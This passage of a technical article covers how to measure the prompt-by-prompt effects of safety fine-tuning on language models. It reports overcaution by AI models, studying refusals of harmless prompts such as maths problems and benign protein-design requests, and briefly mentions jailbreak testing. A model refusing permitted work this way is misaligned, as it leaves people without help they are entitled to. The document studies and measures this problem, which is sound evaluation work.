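Averages also depend on what counts as a refusal. *UpSafe°C* (2025) separated full refusals from partial ones on 1,000 difficult but harmless prompts. Ordinary safety fine-tuning raised full refusals from 26.2% to 39.9%. The paper's own method kept them to 30.1%, but partial refusals rose from 2.2% to 9.7%. Those partial refusals had a median length of about 2,200 characters, compared with 48 for the full ones, and some may have answered the harmless reading of the question. If a judge counts partial refusals as failures too, the two methods look almost equally restrictive.

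### Learned refusal cues

One explanation for needless refusals is that the model learns to refuse the harmless wording that surrounds harmful content in its training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls such wording a refusal trigger. For example, one training request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Removing the harmful part leaves a request for legal and secure access to the cabinet, which a model trained to refuse the original request may also refuse.

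To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts as harmless ones, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. GPT-4o then paraphrased the results in three steps, each further from the original. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that a version of Llama 3 refused before and after safety fine-tuning. The middle column of results is for training on refusals alone, and the last is for training that also included ordinary harmless examples, which received 80% of the weight.

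| Harmless prompt | Before | Refusals only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the training wording | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| First paraphrase | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Second paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Third paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals fell as the wording moved away from the training prompts, which supports the explanation. With mixed training, the refusal rate was 26 points higher for the closest wording than for the most distant. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse almost everything, so the wording could make little difference. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a crude method that is nonetheless unlikely to produce this pattern.

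The mixed training used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. After this training, the model also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. Replacing Alpaca with 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers reduced that figure to 1%.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation based on the model's weights. Training on one prompt changes the model's answer to another in proportion to how similarly the two prompts' outputs depend on the weights. They found that this similarity was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and stayed high throughout training. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. In the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, the refusal rate passed 90% on the harmful prompts and 20% on the harmless ones.

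The wording of the training answers matters as well as the wording of the requests. Kim and Kim trained two versions of Llama 3.1 on 1,024 safety examples. The answers only stated a refusal for one version and only explained why the request was harmful for the other. Both models answered between 0% and 3% of harmful prompts, but the model trained on reasons answered 71% of harmless XSTest prompts, while the model trained on refusal statements answered 24%.

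If refusal cues are the cause, effects on individual prompts should vary in a partly predictable way, with the largest losses on harmless prompts that resemble the refusal examples. An evaluator with access to the training data could measure that resemblance before testing any prompt. The effect on harmful prompts should be in the opposite direction, which is a reason to treat them as a separate group.

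### Differences between harm categories and social groups

Changes in safety also vary with the kind of harm. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on ordinary conversations, using methods that adjust only a small number of weights. They tested 235 resulting versions on eleven categories of hazard. Prompts about child abuse and adult content were among the most sensitive to the training, and overall safety scores often hid losses confined to one category. Results also varied by starting model. Gemma's safety fell most steeply, while Llama's was comparatively stable and Qwen's improved slightly. The study shows that fine-tuning can have uneven side effects, but it does not measure the side effects of safety fine-tuning, because the training data had nothing to do with safety.

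Needless refusals also vary with the social group a prompt mentions. Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. This compares groups of prompts within one model, so it doesn't show that safety training widened the gap.

Category results help show where losses are likely, but a category average can hide effects on individual prompts, just as a benchmark average can. Evaluators still need to sample repeated answers to each prompt to find the ones with losses.

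### Safety results prompt by prompt

No published study appears to report repeated-sampling results for each prompt before and after a safety fine-tuning run. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design, with a comparison of three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researchers wrote 141 prompts about protein design in sets of three. The prompts in a set describe the same kind of task but differ in the target protein: a human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen in the dual-use version. Every model answered each prompt five times, and three judge models labelled the answers.

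The main result on the three releases is still a group measure, Youden's J, which summarizes how well a model's refusals separate risky prompts from benign ones. J is 1 if the model refuses every risky prompt and no benign one, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often. It was 65% lower for Opus 4.7 than for the earlier releases, with no improvement in the detection of dual-use requests. The new release was worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, but J does not show which prompts it treated differently.

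Training may not have caused this. Judges gave 99.8% of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models the same reason code, safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think these refusals are more likely to come from the path through which users reach the models than from the weights. A filter in front of the model could produce the same result. The source matters to a developer who wants to know what a fine-tuning run did, though not to a researcher whose work the service refuses.

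Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, counted individual gains and losses from a different kind of safety intervention, a program that wraps a model in safety instructions and filters without changing its weights. On 150 test prompts, the wrapper fixed 3 results and broke 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, judged by the majority of three runs. For GPT-5.3-Codex, with one run, it fixed 4 and broke 10. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test they used compares only the number fixed with the number broken, so it can't show whether any particular prompt changed. Comparing one answer before with one after can't reliably show that either, since Larsen found that many harmful prompts get different labels from the same unchanged model.

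Other results for individual prompts are only illustrations. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) shows answers from before and after a safety patch, and warns that these examples do not replace results for the whole set of prompts. Lu and colleagues followed three prompts through safety fine-tuning and calculated the total probability that the model gave to a fixed list of refusals, which avoids sampling noise but misses refusals worded differently. For a question about what happens when a hurricane forms, which is harmless and sounds harmless, the refusal probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. A benchmark that samples one answer per prompt would usually have recorded that question as unaffected.

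## Running a trial on one prompt

A trial that would supply these missing results needs two model versions, one prompt, a judge and a few dozen answers from each version. The estimate of the individual effect is

estimated δ_i = (acceptable answers from the new version − acceptable answers from the old version) / K

Most of the work lies in making sure that only the model version differs between the two sets of answers.

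### The protocol

1. Before sampling, write down what counts as an acceptable answer to this prompt, how many repeats to draw, and how to score answers that make no sense.
2. Give both versions the same temperature, tools, limit on answer length and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message).
3. Start a new conversation for every answer, with any memory feature switched off. If the model can use tools, restore the files and accounts they touch to their original state each time.
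4. For each repeat, request one answer from each version, close together in time, and toss a coin to decide which version goes first.
5. Save every answer with the time, the settings and the exact model name, including empty and cut-off answers. Repeat a request only if the service returned an error instead of an answer.
6. When all the answers are in, remove the version names, shuffle the answers and have one judge score them one at a time under the same instructions.

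The measured effect holds only for the settings in step 2. Larsen used no system prompt and capped answers at 512 tokens, but a commercial product may add pages of instructions. An evaluator who wants to know what users experience should therefore copy the product's settings. Some services don't let evaluators choose every setting. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* tested GPT models that do not accept a temperature, so it kept the reasoning effort at "medium" and changed only the model's name.

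Repeating a prompt adds little information at temperature zero, though the lower variation in answers makes that setting attractive. Larsen got exactly the same text from Llama 3.1 on all five attempts for 73% of prompts at temperature zero. Identical repeats don't show the other answers that users get at a normal temperature.

### Which clinical safeguards still matter

A model without memory starts every conversation in the same state, so the trial needs no washout. Clinical trials must also account for period effects, which are changes in a patient's condition that would have happened on either treatment, such as a cold in the second month. A model has no period effects as long as its weights and the software around it stay the same. Evaluators who run an open model on their own machines can keep both fixed.

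Researchers can't be sure that a hosted model, which runs on the company's servers, will stay the same throughout a trial. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at an updated model, but behaviour can also change when a name is tied to fixed weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from June and August 2026 by a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to change. With extended reasoning set to low, the model reasoned before answering on 59% of attempts in June and on none in August. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the software that routes, filters and samples requests, which the company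 says can cause minor differences.

Alternating the two versions protects against much of this. Suppose a change to the service halfway through a trial makes both versions 20 points less likely to give an acceptable answer. If the evaluator had collected all the old version's answers first, as Xu and Wu did, fine-tuning would appear to have caused the 20-point drop. If the evaluator alternates, each version's rate of acceptable answers over the whole trial falls by about 10 points, and the difference between them stays the same. Alternating does not help if the company changes only one version, but the evaluator can notice that shift by using the saved times to compare early answers with late ones.

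The judge can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o as the judge that showed a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers had checked that the dated model name was the same, and they attribute the difference to a silent update. Someone who scored the old version's answers in May and the new version's in June would mistake such an update for an effect of fine-tuning. Scoring all the answers in one shuffled batch avoids this, and saving the answers lets you rescore them with another judge.

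Random order also limits the damage when a service fails. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had four judge models score the work of 35 coding agents in random order, with the agents' names hidden. One judge stopped responding after 87% of the verdicts. If the judges had scored one agent at a time, the last few agents would have had no verdicts from that judge.

### How much refusals vary at fixed settings

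Larsen's figure of 18% to 28% of harmful prompts changing label pools attempts at four temperatures. This table separates the temperatures and gives the share of the 876 prompts that received more than one label in five attempts:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
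| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

On average, about half of the rise comes between temperatures 0 and 0.3, and for Qwen 3 there is almost none after that.

These figures use Larsen's three labels, but a trial needs only two. An average of 24.9% of prompts changed label over all twenty attempts. The share falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

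The variation was also concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared the most common label), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the results suggest that repeats matter most where the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear.

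Answers to other kinds of prompts also vary like this. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each. Differences among a model's answers to the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas.

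### Errors by the judge

Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 answers in Larsen's study, which came from two of the four models. They agreed on 89.1%. Both called most answers refusals, though, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

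The Llama judge labelled as refusals 940 answers that Haiku labelled as full compliance, while the reverse happened for only 6 answers. Overall, the Llama judge counted 87% of the answers as refusals and Haiku counted 80%. An evaluator who used Haiku for the old version of the model and the Llama judge for the new one would find almost 7 points more refusals even if the model had not changed.

A judge can also label identical answers differently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, and Haiku's labels differed for 9 of those prompts. For Llama 3.1, they differed for 1 of 643 such prompts. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which Larsen thinks contributed, so a lower temperature for the judge would probably help.

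To see what errors do to an effect, let *s* be the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of unacceptable answers that it wrongly accepts. If the true probability of an acceptable answer is p, the judge will accept a share

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If *s* and *f* are the same for both versions, the measured effect is the true one multiplied by (s − f). *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.05. The factor is 0.85, so a true gain of 20 points shows up as 17. These errors shrink the measured effect, but they can't reverse it as long as the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones.

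Judging errors that differ between the versions are more dangerous. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the chance of an acceptable answer from 80% to 75%, and the judge accepts 95% of acceptable answers from either version. But it accepts 10% of the old version's bad answers and 50% of the new version's, perhaps because those sound more careful.

old version: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78%

new version: 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 84%

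A true loss of 5 points now looks like a gain of about 6. More repeats would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Safety training is likely to cause this problem because it changes the style of answers as well as their content. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) gave judge models two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start. Most judges strongly preferred the apologetic copy as the safer one, in up to 98% of cases. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), the share of unsafe answers that one safety judge missed rose by 24 percentage points when the answers were rewritten as stories, although human judgements hardly changed. Hiding which version wrote an answer doesn't prevent either effect, because the style is still in the text.

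Li measured how much such errors matter when one fixed judge compares successive versions. Tests provided an independent check on each program the coding agents wrote. Judges were more likely to wrongly accept a failed program if it came from a more capable agent, even on the same task. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4, the test pass rate rose by 4 points (the confidence interval included zero), but three judges' verdicts showed a gain of between 10 and 16 points.

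In a separate test on customer-service conversations about retail orders, GPT-4o's task completion rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, rated GPT-4o 18 points higher. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude often did both, and the judge marked it down for this, while the official score depended only on the final state of the database. The reversal came partly from this difference in how success was defined, which is a reason to settle the scoring rule before running a trial.

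The usual remedy is to have people label a sample of answers, estimate *s* and *f* from it and solve the equation for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for a single score, but a comparison needs labelled answers from both versions. If the evaluator in the example above used the old version's error rates for the new one, the false gain would grow from 6 points to 7. In Li's coding data, this shortcut raised the average error in a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. The judges were so weak that s − f was often below 0.4, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake.

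A small sample from each version may not be enough either. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied how often models made claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up messages. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (a summary of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.92, but it wrongly flagged 3% to 33% of the sound answers, depending on the message. Those rates came from only 20 to 38 answers each, so a formal test couldn't rule out that they were equal. In one comparison, a correction based on 48 labelled answers per message reduced an apparent effect of 11 points to 3, with an interval from −15 to +20.

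Labelling the compared answers directly worked better. On 300 matched cases, one apparent effect shrank from 9.3 points to 2.3 when a second model labelled every answer. The second model could also be wrong, and Crayton had no human labels to check it against. A trial with 50 repeats of a single prompt produces only 100 answers, so a person can read them all if a decision depends on the result.

Human labels are also noisy. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled 1,200 answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their kappa on whether an answer was a refusal was 0.65, close to that of Larsen's two judge models.

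### Answers that make no sense

Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write sensible answers, and a safety judge may then mislabel its replies as unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. The model often answered harmful requests with a single letter, such as "C". These replies were harmless, but the judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of them unsafe. The most accurate version from this training had a measured harmful-response rate of 49%, up from 27% for the original model. The researchers conclude that the judge misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

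The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A benchmark that counts compliance will record a garbled reply to a harmful request as a success, because the reply contains no usable help. In Larsen's data, answers at the highest temperature had the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, and Larsen suspects that some of those answers were too incoherent to help anyone.

The Qwen researchers recommend always reporting *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model. High values are a sign of incoherent text. Chang and colleagues used a simpler filter. They removed answers that repeated themselves or echoed the prompt, then calculated each model's rate from the rest.

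But removing incoherent answers can hide a loss. Suppose the old version gives 40 acceptable and 10 unacceptable answers to a harmless question, while the new version gives 20 acceptable, 5 unacceptable and 25 incoherent ones. Without the incoherent answers, both versions score 80% and the effect is zero. If incoherent answers count as failures, as they should for someone who wanted an answer, the new version scores 40% and the effect is −40 points. For a harmful request, the right score is less obvious, because an incoherent answer is useless but does no damage. It is therefore best to give incoherent answers their own label and report how many each version produced.

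### The standard error of one prompt's effect

Even with a perfect judge, chance affects how many of the K answers are acceptable. The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p). The two sets of answers are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the estimated effect is

SE = √( [p_i0(1 − p_i0) + p_i1(1 − p_i1)] / K )

The table gives its value when both versions are equally likely to give an acceptable answer, along with the margin of error for an approximate 95% confidence interval.

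| Chance of an acceptable answer | Repeats per version | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 22 points | ±44 points |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 points | ±20 points |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9.7 points | ±19 points |
| 0.95 | 50 | 4.4 points | ±9 points |

Ten repeats can therefore detect only very large effects on a prompt with a probability near 0.5. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, so getting it down to 5 percentage points at a probability of 0.5 would take 200 answers from each version.

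In practice the evaluator doesn't know the probabilities and has to use the observed shares, which makes the formula unreliable when the shares are near 0 or 1. If both versions have a 95% chance of an acceptable answer, there is a 36% chance that both will score ten out of ten. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, although ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and fifty out of fifty with one as low as 94%. Exact methods for small counts avoid this problem.

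The formula already accounts for the judge's random mistakes, because they are part of the variation in the scores. But correcting for the judge's errors increases the uncertainty. With the judge from the earlier example, the evaluator has to divide both the effect and its standard error by 0.85, which raises 22 points to 26. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates adds to this.

### One checkpoint or a training method

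The treatment in this trial is the whole difference between the two versions. If the developer also changed a filter or the system prompt, the measured effect includes those changes. The developer can isolate the effect of the safety examples by comparing the new version with a model that had the same further training without those examples.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a similar control in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instructions, which made the models fulfil more harmful requests. The rise was much smaller when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. The rise therefore seems to have come more from the content of the training data than from the process of fine-tuning.

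Each run of a training method also involves chance, because a random seed determines such things as the order of the examples, and different seeds produce different weights. A trial on one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) supports claims about that checkpoint. That is enough for a company deciding whether to release it, but supporting a claim about the training method requires several runs.

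Fraser and colleagues repeated every run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 150 checkpoints. In the most extreme case, models trained with the same data and settings fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap comes from random sampling of the answers, but the scores also differed between seeds at temperature zero.

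That training had nothing to do with safety. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested seed variation more directly by training Qwen3-8B with two seeds to refuse certain requests. The gap between seeds was at most 2.3 points for unsafe answers but reached 8.0 points for needless refusals on XSTest. The 8.0-point gap is twice the rise in refusals that *STAR-S* measured on the same benchmark with a single model, so a small change in needless refusals after one run is weak evidence about the method.

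Averages don't show whether the same prompts change each time. Chang and colleagues tested this on 150 models of 1 billion weights each. They gave every model more than 3,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests reworded to get past safety training), repeating each one twenty times. For each pair of models, they correlated the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for sampling noise. The average correlation was 0.984 for models that shared their original training and differed only in the seed of the later training, which included safety examples. It fell to 0.811 when the original training also used a different seed.

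These results suggest that repeating safety fine-tuning on the same starting model affects mostly the same prompts. Some differences remain even at a correlation of 0.984. If refusal rates vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, and both runs have the same average, the runs typically differ by about 5 points on a given prompt. At a correlation of 0.811, they differ by about 18 points. Since both runs start from the same old version, any difference in their final rates is also a difference in δ_i.

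Let ω be the standard deviation of a prompt's true effect across training runs. If the evaluator tests R checkpoints with K answers from each, and draws R × K answers from the old version, the standard error for the method's average effect on that prompt is

SE = √( ω²/R + [p_i0(1 − p_i0) + p_i1(1 − p_i1)] / (R·K) )

More answers from the same checkpoint reduce only the second term. If ω is 5 points and every version has a 95% chance of giving an acceptable answer, fifty answers from one checkpoint give a standard error of 6.6 points, and even unlimited answers from that checkpoint could not bring it below 5. Ten answers from each of five checkpoints give a standard error of 4.9 points.

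## The Bayesian mixed model and how it pools prompts

Ten answers per version reveal little about one prompt, but the hundreds of prompts in a benchmark together show how large the effects of a fine-tuning run tend to be. The Bayesian mixed model uses all the prompts to estimate the average effect, the spread of effects and each prompt's effect at the same time. It is called "mixed" because some of its quantities are common to all prompts and others vary by prompt.

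### Building the model

For each prompt i, we count the acceptable answers among K from the old version (y_i0) and K from the new one (y_i1). If the answers are independent and each version's chance of giving an acceptable answer stays fixed, each count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. The symbol ~ means "follows".

y_i0 ~ Binomial(K, p_i0)

y_i1 ~ Binomial(K, p_i1)

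We then convert the two probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has about 2.9, and 5% has about −2.9. Log-odds can take any value, so adding an effect to them cannot push a probability below 0% or above 100%.

log-odds of p_i0 = a_i

log-odds of p_i1 = a_i + b_i

Here a_i is the prompt's baseline under the old version, and b_i is the effect of fine-tuning in log-odds. An effect of −1 takes a prompt from 50% to 27%, but one at 95% only to 87%. The individual effect δ_i is the new version's probability minus the old version's, after converting both from log-odds. Since b_i and δ_i always have the same sign, a prompt harmed on one scale is also harmed on the other.

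Up to this point each prompt stands alone. The third step connects them by assuming that the pairs of baselines and effects come from one joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions:

(a_i, b_i) ~ Normal(means m_a and m_b, standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, correlation ρ)

This assumption is sensible only if the prompts are exchangeable. Harmful and harmless prompts, for example, need separate distributions if fine-tuning is likely to affect them differently.

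The last step is to choose *priors*, probability distributions that describe which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Bayes' rule combines the priors with the data to give the *posterior*, the distribution of plausible values afterwards. The following priors are a reasonable starting point:

| Symbol | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| m_a | Average baseline | Normal(0, 1.5) |
| m_b | Average effect | Normal(0, 1) |
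| σ_a | Spread of the baselines | Half-normal(2) |
| σ_b | Spread of the effects | Half-normal(1) |
| ρ | Correlation between baseline and effect | Uniform from −1 to 1 |

The second number in each normal prior is its standard deviation. A half-normal is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, which suits a spread because a spread can't be negative. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models generalize grammar across languages, used a similar prior, half-normal(1), for the spread between test items. The prior for σ_a is wider here because many safety prompts almost always or almost never get an acceptable answer.

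The average effect μ and the spread τ describe the δ_i, so they are on the probability scale. For prompts near 50%, a τ of 0.15 corresponds to a σ_b of about 0.6 on the log-odds scale. The same change in log-odds moves some probabilities further than others, so the conversion is different for prompts near 0 or 100%, and τ can be above zero even when σ_b is zero.

### Shrinkage

Setting σ_b to zero would give every prompt the same effect in log-odds, which is *complete pooling*. Letting σ_b grow without limit would give *no pooling*, where each prompt's effect is estimated from its own answers alone. Partial pooling estimates σ_b from the data, and this determines how much each prompt's estimate depends on the answers to other prompts.

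The amount of shrinkage is easiest to see in a simplified version that works directly with probabilities. Let d_i be the observed effect for prompt i and s its standard error. Treat the chance error as normal, and suppose that μ and τ are known:

d_i ~ Normal(δ_i, s)

δ_i ~ Normal(μ, τ)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves. Their product is highest at the value of δ_i that makes this sum smallest:

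(d_i − δ_i)² / s² + (δ_i − μ)² / τ²

The first term grows as the estimate moves away from the prompt's own data, and the second grows as it moves away from the group mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

estimate of δ_i = μ + w · (d_i − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w is the fraction of the distance between a prompt's raw estimate and the group mean that remains after pooling. It rises with τ and falls with s. The posterior standard deviation is s√w, which is always smaller than s.

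Suppose μ is 0.03, τ is 0.15, and one prompt's rate of acceptable answers fell by 30 percentage points. For a prompt with probabilities near 0.5, s² is about 0.05 with ten repeats and 0.01 with fifty.

| | 10 repeats | 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Estimated effect | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| 95% interval | −0.32 to +0.17 | −0.36 to −0.04 |
| Probability that δ_i is negative | 72% | 99% |

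With ten repeats, the estimate is 0.03 + 0.31 × (−0.33) = −0.07. The posterior standard deviation is 0.12, so zero lies about 0.58 standard deviations above the estimate. In a bell curve, 72% of the area lies below that point, so the probability of harm is 72%. Without pooling, the same ten answers per version would give a probability of 91%. Pooling lowers it because the other prompts show that a true loss of 30 points is rare, so bad luck probably accounts for part of this one. With fifty repeats, luck could account for much less of the loss.

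Shrinkage introduces some bias because it pulls the estimates for even truly unusual prompts towards the mean, but it reduces the typical error across the whole set. Bob Carpenter's tutorial for Stan, a program that fits Bayesian models, illustrates this with 18 baseball players and their first 45 attempts at a hit in the 1970 season. Using each player's early success rate to predict the rest of his season gives a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. Partial pooling reduces the error to about 3.8 points, though it doesn't improve the estimate for every player. Roberto Clemente started at 40%, the model shrank his estimate to 29%, and he finished at 35%. Complete pooling does almost as well, with an error of about 4 points, because the early data contain little evidence that the players differ.

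The simplified formula fails for prompts where the rate of acceptable answers is near 0 or 100%. When every answer from both versions is acceptable, the estimated standard error is zero, which is misleading. This makes w equal to 1, so the formula gives an effect of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The full model avoids this because it uses the binomial counts.

### Origins in medicine and testing

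This way of combining trials comes from clinical research. *Combining single patient (N-of-1) trials to estimate population treatment effects* (Zucker, Schmid and colleagues, 1997) applied a hierarchical Bayesian model to 23 published trials of the drug amitriptyline against a placebo for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. "Hierarchical" means the model has one level for each patient's measurements and another for the differences between patients. Each patient's estimate fell between that patient's own result and the population average. How close it was to each depended on how much the patient's measurements varied and how much patients differed from one another.

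Schmid and Yang's general model for a single patient can include a trend over time, correlation between neighbouring measurements, and carryover. A model for a single prompt can usually omit all three, because each answer starts from the same state. For yes-or-no outcomes, they recommend the same log-odds structure as above. They describe a long-running dispute over whether baselines should share a common distribution. If baselines share one, differences between them influence the estimated treatment effects. Some statisticians object to this in a randomized trial, where the comparison within each patient is already fair. Schmid and Yang left the baselines unpooled when they combined the diet trials. Leaving baselines unpooled works less well for prompts with ten answers per version, because a prompt with no failures has no finite log-odds estimate of its own.

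The closest match to the model for prompts comes from educational testing, where researchers ask whether a teaching method improves scores on some test questions more than others. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to medicine in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*. SSRIs are a common class of antidepressant. Trials usually measure their effect by a patient's total score on the Hamilton scale, a questionnaire whose 17 items cover symptoms such as low mood, guilt and insomnia. The total can't show whether the drugs relieve some symptoms and worsen others.

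Gilbert and colleagues gave each item its own baseline and treatment effect, and allowed the two to be correlated. Their data came from 24 trials and covered 5,313 patients with six-week scores. Each patient received either an SSRI or a placebo, and the many patients who answered the same item correspond to repeated answers to one prompt. The average effect was −0.20 in log-odds, meaning fewer or milder symptoms, and the item effects had a standard deviation of 0.18. For a new symptom of the same general kind, the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.58 to +0.17, so SSRIs could make some symptoms worse even though they help on average. The analysis excluded almost 3,000 patients without six-week scores, including people who stopped because of side effects, so it may overstate the drugs' benefit.

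Allowing the effects to differ also raised the standard error of the average effect from 0.027 to 0.052, which is equivalent to losing about three quarters of the sample. Gilbert and colleagues checked this with simulated trials in which they knew the true effects. When effects differed between items but the analysis assumed they were all equal, the standard errors were up to 50% too small, although the estimated average effect was close to the truth.

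The same thing happens with prompts. For N prompts drawn from a larger population, the standard error of the estimated average effect is

SE(μ) = √( (τ² + s²) / N )

With τ at 0.15, fifty repeats and 100 prompts, this gives 1.8 percentage points. An analyst who ignored τ would report 1.0 point, which is 45% too small. With ten repeats, the figure would be only 17% too small. The error grows with more repeats because they reduce the noise in the answers but not the differences between prompts. The smaller figure is correct only if the analyst is interested in those 100 prompts and no others. A developer who wants to know about the requests users will send next month needs the larger one.

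### Why the correlation with the baseline matters

The correlation ρ tells the model where to shrink a prompt. If fine-tuning mainly repairs prompts that were doing badly, prompts with high baselines have smaller effects and ρ is negative. The expected effect for a prompt with baseline a_i is then

m_b + ρ · (σ_b / σ_a) · (a_i − m_a)

If the average effect m_b is 0.2, the spreads are σ_b = 0.6 and σ_a = 2, and the correlation is −0.5, then a prompt whose baseline is 2 units below average has an expected effect of +0.5, and one 2 units above average has an expected effect of −0.1. With few repeats, the model would shrink the second prompt's estimated effect towards that small loss, whereas a model without the correlation would shrink it towards the average gain of 0.2.

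Estimating ρ from the raw data would be misleading. Regression to the mean, which complicated Cacioli's results, makes measured baselines and apparent gains negatively correlated even when the true effects are unrelated to the true baselines. The mixed model can separate this spurious correlation from the true one because its binomial layer accounts for chance and its normal layer describes the true values.

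Forcing ρ to be zero also amounts to assuming that the new version is less consistent across prompts than the old one, because adding effects that are unrelated to baselines can only increase the variation between prompts in log-odds. That assumption is wrong for any fine-tuning run that brings the worst prompts up to the level of the rest.

In the antidepressant data, the correlation was about −0.5, so the drugs tended to help most with the most common symptoms. Much of this correlation came from six items that measure the core symptoms of depression. Once the model gave that group its own average effect, the correlation nearly vanished and the variance in item effects fell by half. A strong correlation can therefore mean that the items belong to distinct groups.

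The correlation also affects claims about who benefits. In a second set of simulations, Gilbert and colleagues simulated a treatment that helped patients with mild and severe symptoms equally. When item effects were strongly correlated with item baselines, an analysis that assumed equal item effects found a difference in benefit between the two groups. Including the correlation in the model removed this false result. In a study of several language models, an analyst could make the same mistake and conclude that a fine-tuning method works better on models that were safer to begin with.

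### Sensitivity to the prior on the spread

The result for a noisy prompt depends heavily on τ. The table repeats the example of an observed 30-point loss for three values of τ, with μ still at 0.03.

| Spread τ | Estimate, 10 repeats | Probability of harm | Estimate, 50 repeats | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.01 | 38% | −0.04 | 79% |
| 0.15 | −0.07 | 72% | −0.20 | 99% |
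| 0.30 | −0.18 | 85% | −0.27 | over 99% |

With ten repeats, changing τ from 0.05 to 0.15 changes the conclusion about a prompt from "probably improved" to "probably got worse", so it matters whether the data or the prior determines τ.

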